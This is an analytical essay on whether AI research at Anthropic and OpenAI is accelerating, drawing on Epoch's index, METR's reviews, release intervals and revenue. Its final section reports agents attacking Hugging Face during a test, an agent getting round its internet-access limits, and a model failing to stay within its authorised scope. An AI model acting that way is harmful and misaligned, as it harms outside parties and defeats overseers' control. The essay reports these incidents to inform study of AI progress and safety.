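Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimated that the rate since September 2024 was 14 points a year.

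A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of METR's stricter time horizon, which requires success on 80 per cent of tasks. By that rule, the doubling time fell from nearly eight months to four in 2024, then stayed there for more than two years.

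The latest scores are above this trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. At 14 or 15 points a year, the record would have risen by less than three points in the two months between the releases, so Fable 5.2 came about two months early. They call this result "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 174 later that month, according to *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter. If the next few records are equally early, 2026 will look like a second change of pace.

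### A second change of pace at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. METR examined this and other internal data for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind the conclusions.

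Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (ifeng, 2026) gives the two rates as about 15 and 29 points a year. If Naam's rule holds for Anthropic's index, the doubling time fell from four months to two.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

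Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which could explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when the competitors' models are included. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this does not directly conflict with their finding, because spending also covers staff, data and experiments.

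METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes played a larger part at the start. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of this in their model was below 4 per cent, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress. They put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

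In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes the chart of scores as a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep in October 2025. An accelerating feedback loop should make the line keep getting steeper, but one year of data isn't enough to tell the two shapes apart. Suppose the pace jumped at once from 15 points a year to 28.5 and stayed there. The score would rise by 28.5 points in a year. It would rise by the same amount if the pace instead climbed steadily from 15 to 42 and was still climbing when the data ended, and the two lines would never be more than about three and a half points apart.

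Successive estimates of the acceleration have risen, which could mean that the pace is still climbing. Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9 after including newer internal models. All three figures are within METR's margin of error, so the rise could also be chance.

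Anthropic has set a threshold for extra precautions at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November Anthropic again declined to declare the threshold crossed, this time for Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that decision, argues that after METR's report the company could not be confident that the model was below the threshold. The best estimate of AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.7, below the threshold of two, but the uncertainty extends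 well above two.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

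The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) had criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

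Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. That would happen if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. Making that 55 per cent instantaneous would raise the overall speed-up only to about 2.2. Further acceleration would have to come mainly from automating the other 45 per cent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 23 per cent of the company's real two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These are also self-reported estimates. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the research.

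Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence against a fast takeoff. He estimates that agents' 80 per cent horizon, the length of task they can complete 80 per cent of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

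The first finding matters less than the second. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months it would delay any given level of ability by about 20 months without changing the growth rate.

The slow growth is more important, but it depends on the success rate Naam chose. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points. At that slope, the length of task at which agents succeed 23 per cent of the time would have roughly quadrupled between March and October. That is two doublings in seven months, close to METR's pace. Agents may be getting better at long tasks quickly while still failing often at short ones, perhaps because real work often involves unclear instructions and missing information. Reliability probably matters more for a research loop that runs without people, which favours Naam's choice.

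METR's latest tests also found weaknesses in judgement. According to Newsroom America, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As with these tasks, nobody can quickly check whether a research direction is a good choice, so training with automatic checks does little to improve how AI systems choose one.

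### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Faster research now does not mean that research will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate by itself with a fixed supply of chips.

He divides the loop into three links. More capable AI has to provide more research labour, which has to produce more research, which has to produce more capable AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in test scores brought a large rise in useful labour.

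On the second link, he argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strictest version of the computing-power objection, in which extra researchers are useless without extra chips. It does not rule out a computing shortage that begins to matter later, which he always considered more plausible. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, so the doubling time of these additions has lengthened from under five months to nine.

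Davidson thinks the third link is only a little stronger. Some recent progress came from new methods, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. If those methods made progress easier for everyone, they would explain part of the speed-up even if AI systems did none of the research. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the study and is not confident in it.

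Lifland and colleagues, who are less cautious, expect AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. One of their simplest methods extends the recent pace of improvement without further acceleration and still gives a date before the end of 2027. Their date therefore depends on the recent pace lasting another year and on their estimate of how far AI still has to go being right, but not on shrinking intervals.

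### Shrinking intervals from names and totals

The releases of OpenAI's numbered models seem to show the old argument coming true.

| Model | Release | Time since the previous model | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 months | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 months | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 months | 169 |

The interval ratio is 0.88 for the first pair of gaps and 0.45 for the second. If each later gap were 0.45 times the one before it, infinitely many GPTs would arrive by July 2027. With a ratio of 0.88, they would arrive by mid-2034.

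OpenAI decides which model gets the next whole number, and it has not required equal improvements. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4, while GPT-6 Astra scored only 19 more than GPT-5. At the rate of progress between GPT-5 and GPT-6, a 24-point gain would have taken 16 to 17 months. About a fifth of the apparent drop in time between releases therefore comes from giving a new number to a smaller improvement. Most of the rest reflects faster progress after April 2024, partway between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

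Revenue is measured in a clear unit, and it too has been doubling faster. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The doubling time fell from about seven months to five and then to four.

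But this result didn't require either of the two largest companies to speed up. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. If both kept growing at these rates, the total's growth rate would rise toward tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, but no higher. Hanson's growth modes add up in the same way, with a small, fast-growing part of the economy eventually making up most of the total. Todd doesn't doubt either trend so far, but leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing at that rate once it earns most of the revenue.

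### The missing measurement of generation time

The most direct test of a limit date would be a record of generation times. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists figures that companies could track, such as how researchers spend their time, what share of the research budget goes to computing, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. It notes that existing data come mainly from tests of ability and cover few of the effects of automation. The proposed measures would help show how far AI has taken over research, but calculating a generation time also requires dates that link one system's discoveries to the next system.

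The closest published figures come from METR's report. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026, so the gaps between them are probably one to two months. That looks like a large fall from the gap of one to two years between successive leading models that Davidson estimated in 2025.

But the two figures measure different things. A company can train several models at once, and some may be variants of one another. If the July model's discoveries were first used in a model that finished in October, the generation time was three months, even though another model finished in between. If the later models were already in training by July, the generation time may have been longer. Even with a reliable generation time for 2026, calculating an interval ratio would require at least one more from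 another round.

Release dates are even less useful. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is a variant of the second of these three models, so Anthropic had already finished training a newer model by then. Outsiders who measure progress by releases see each step months late, and the delay can vary between models.

### Pauses and a shelved release

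Some of those delays are deliberate. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models, because an agent had got round the limits on its internet access. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

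GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, two months or more after GPT-6 Astra instead of about one. A curve fitted to OpenAI's release dates would show a slowdown, although the company's ability to build models may not have changed. The Hugging Face attack also affected what the company's staff worked on. OpenAI says that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September, and that it grew significantly faster after the company responded to the attack.

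More such decisions may follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has since proposed tracking how well each new model predicts text before any further training, a measure that could help companies coordinate.

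A pause of fixed length matters more as rounds get shorter. Two weeks adds about 4 per cent to a one-year round and 25 per cent to an eight-week round. If companies had to test every new model for two weeks before using it for research, no round could be shorter than two weeks, which would rule out a limit date just as a slow factory would. The pauses of 2026 were responses to particular incidents, and none set a lasting minimum on the length of a round.
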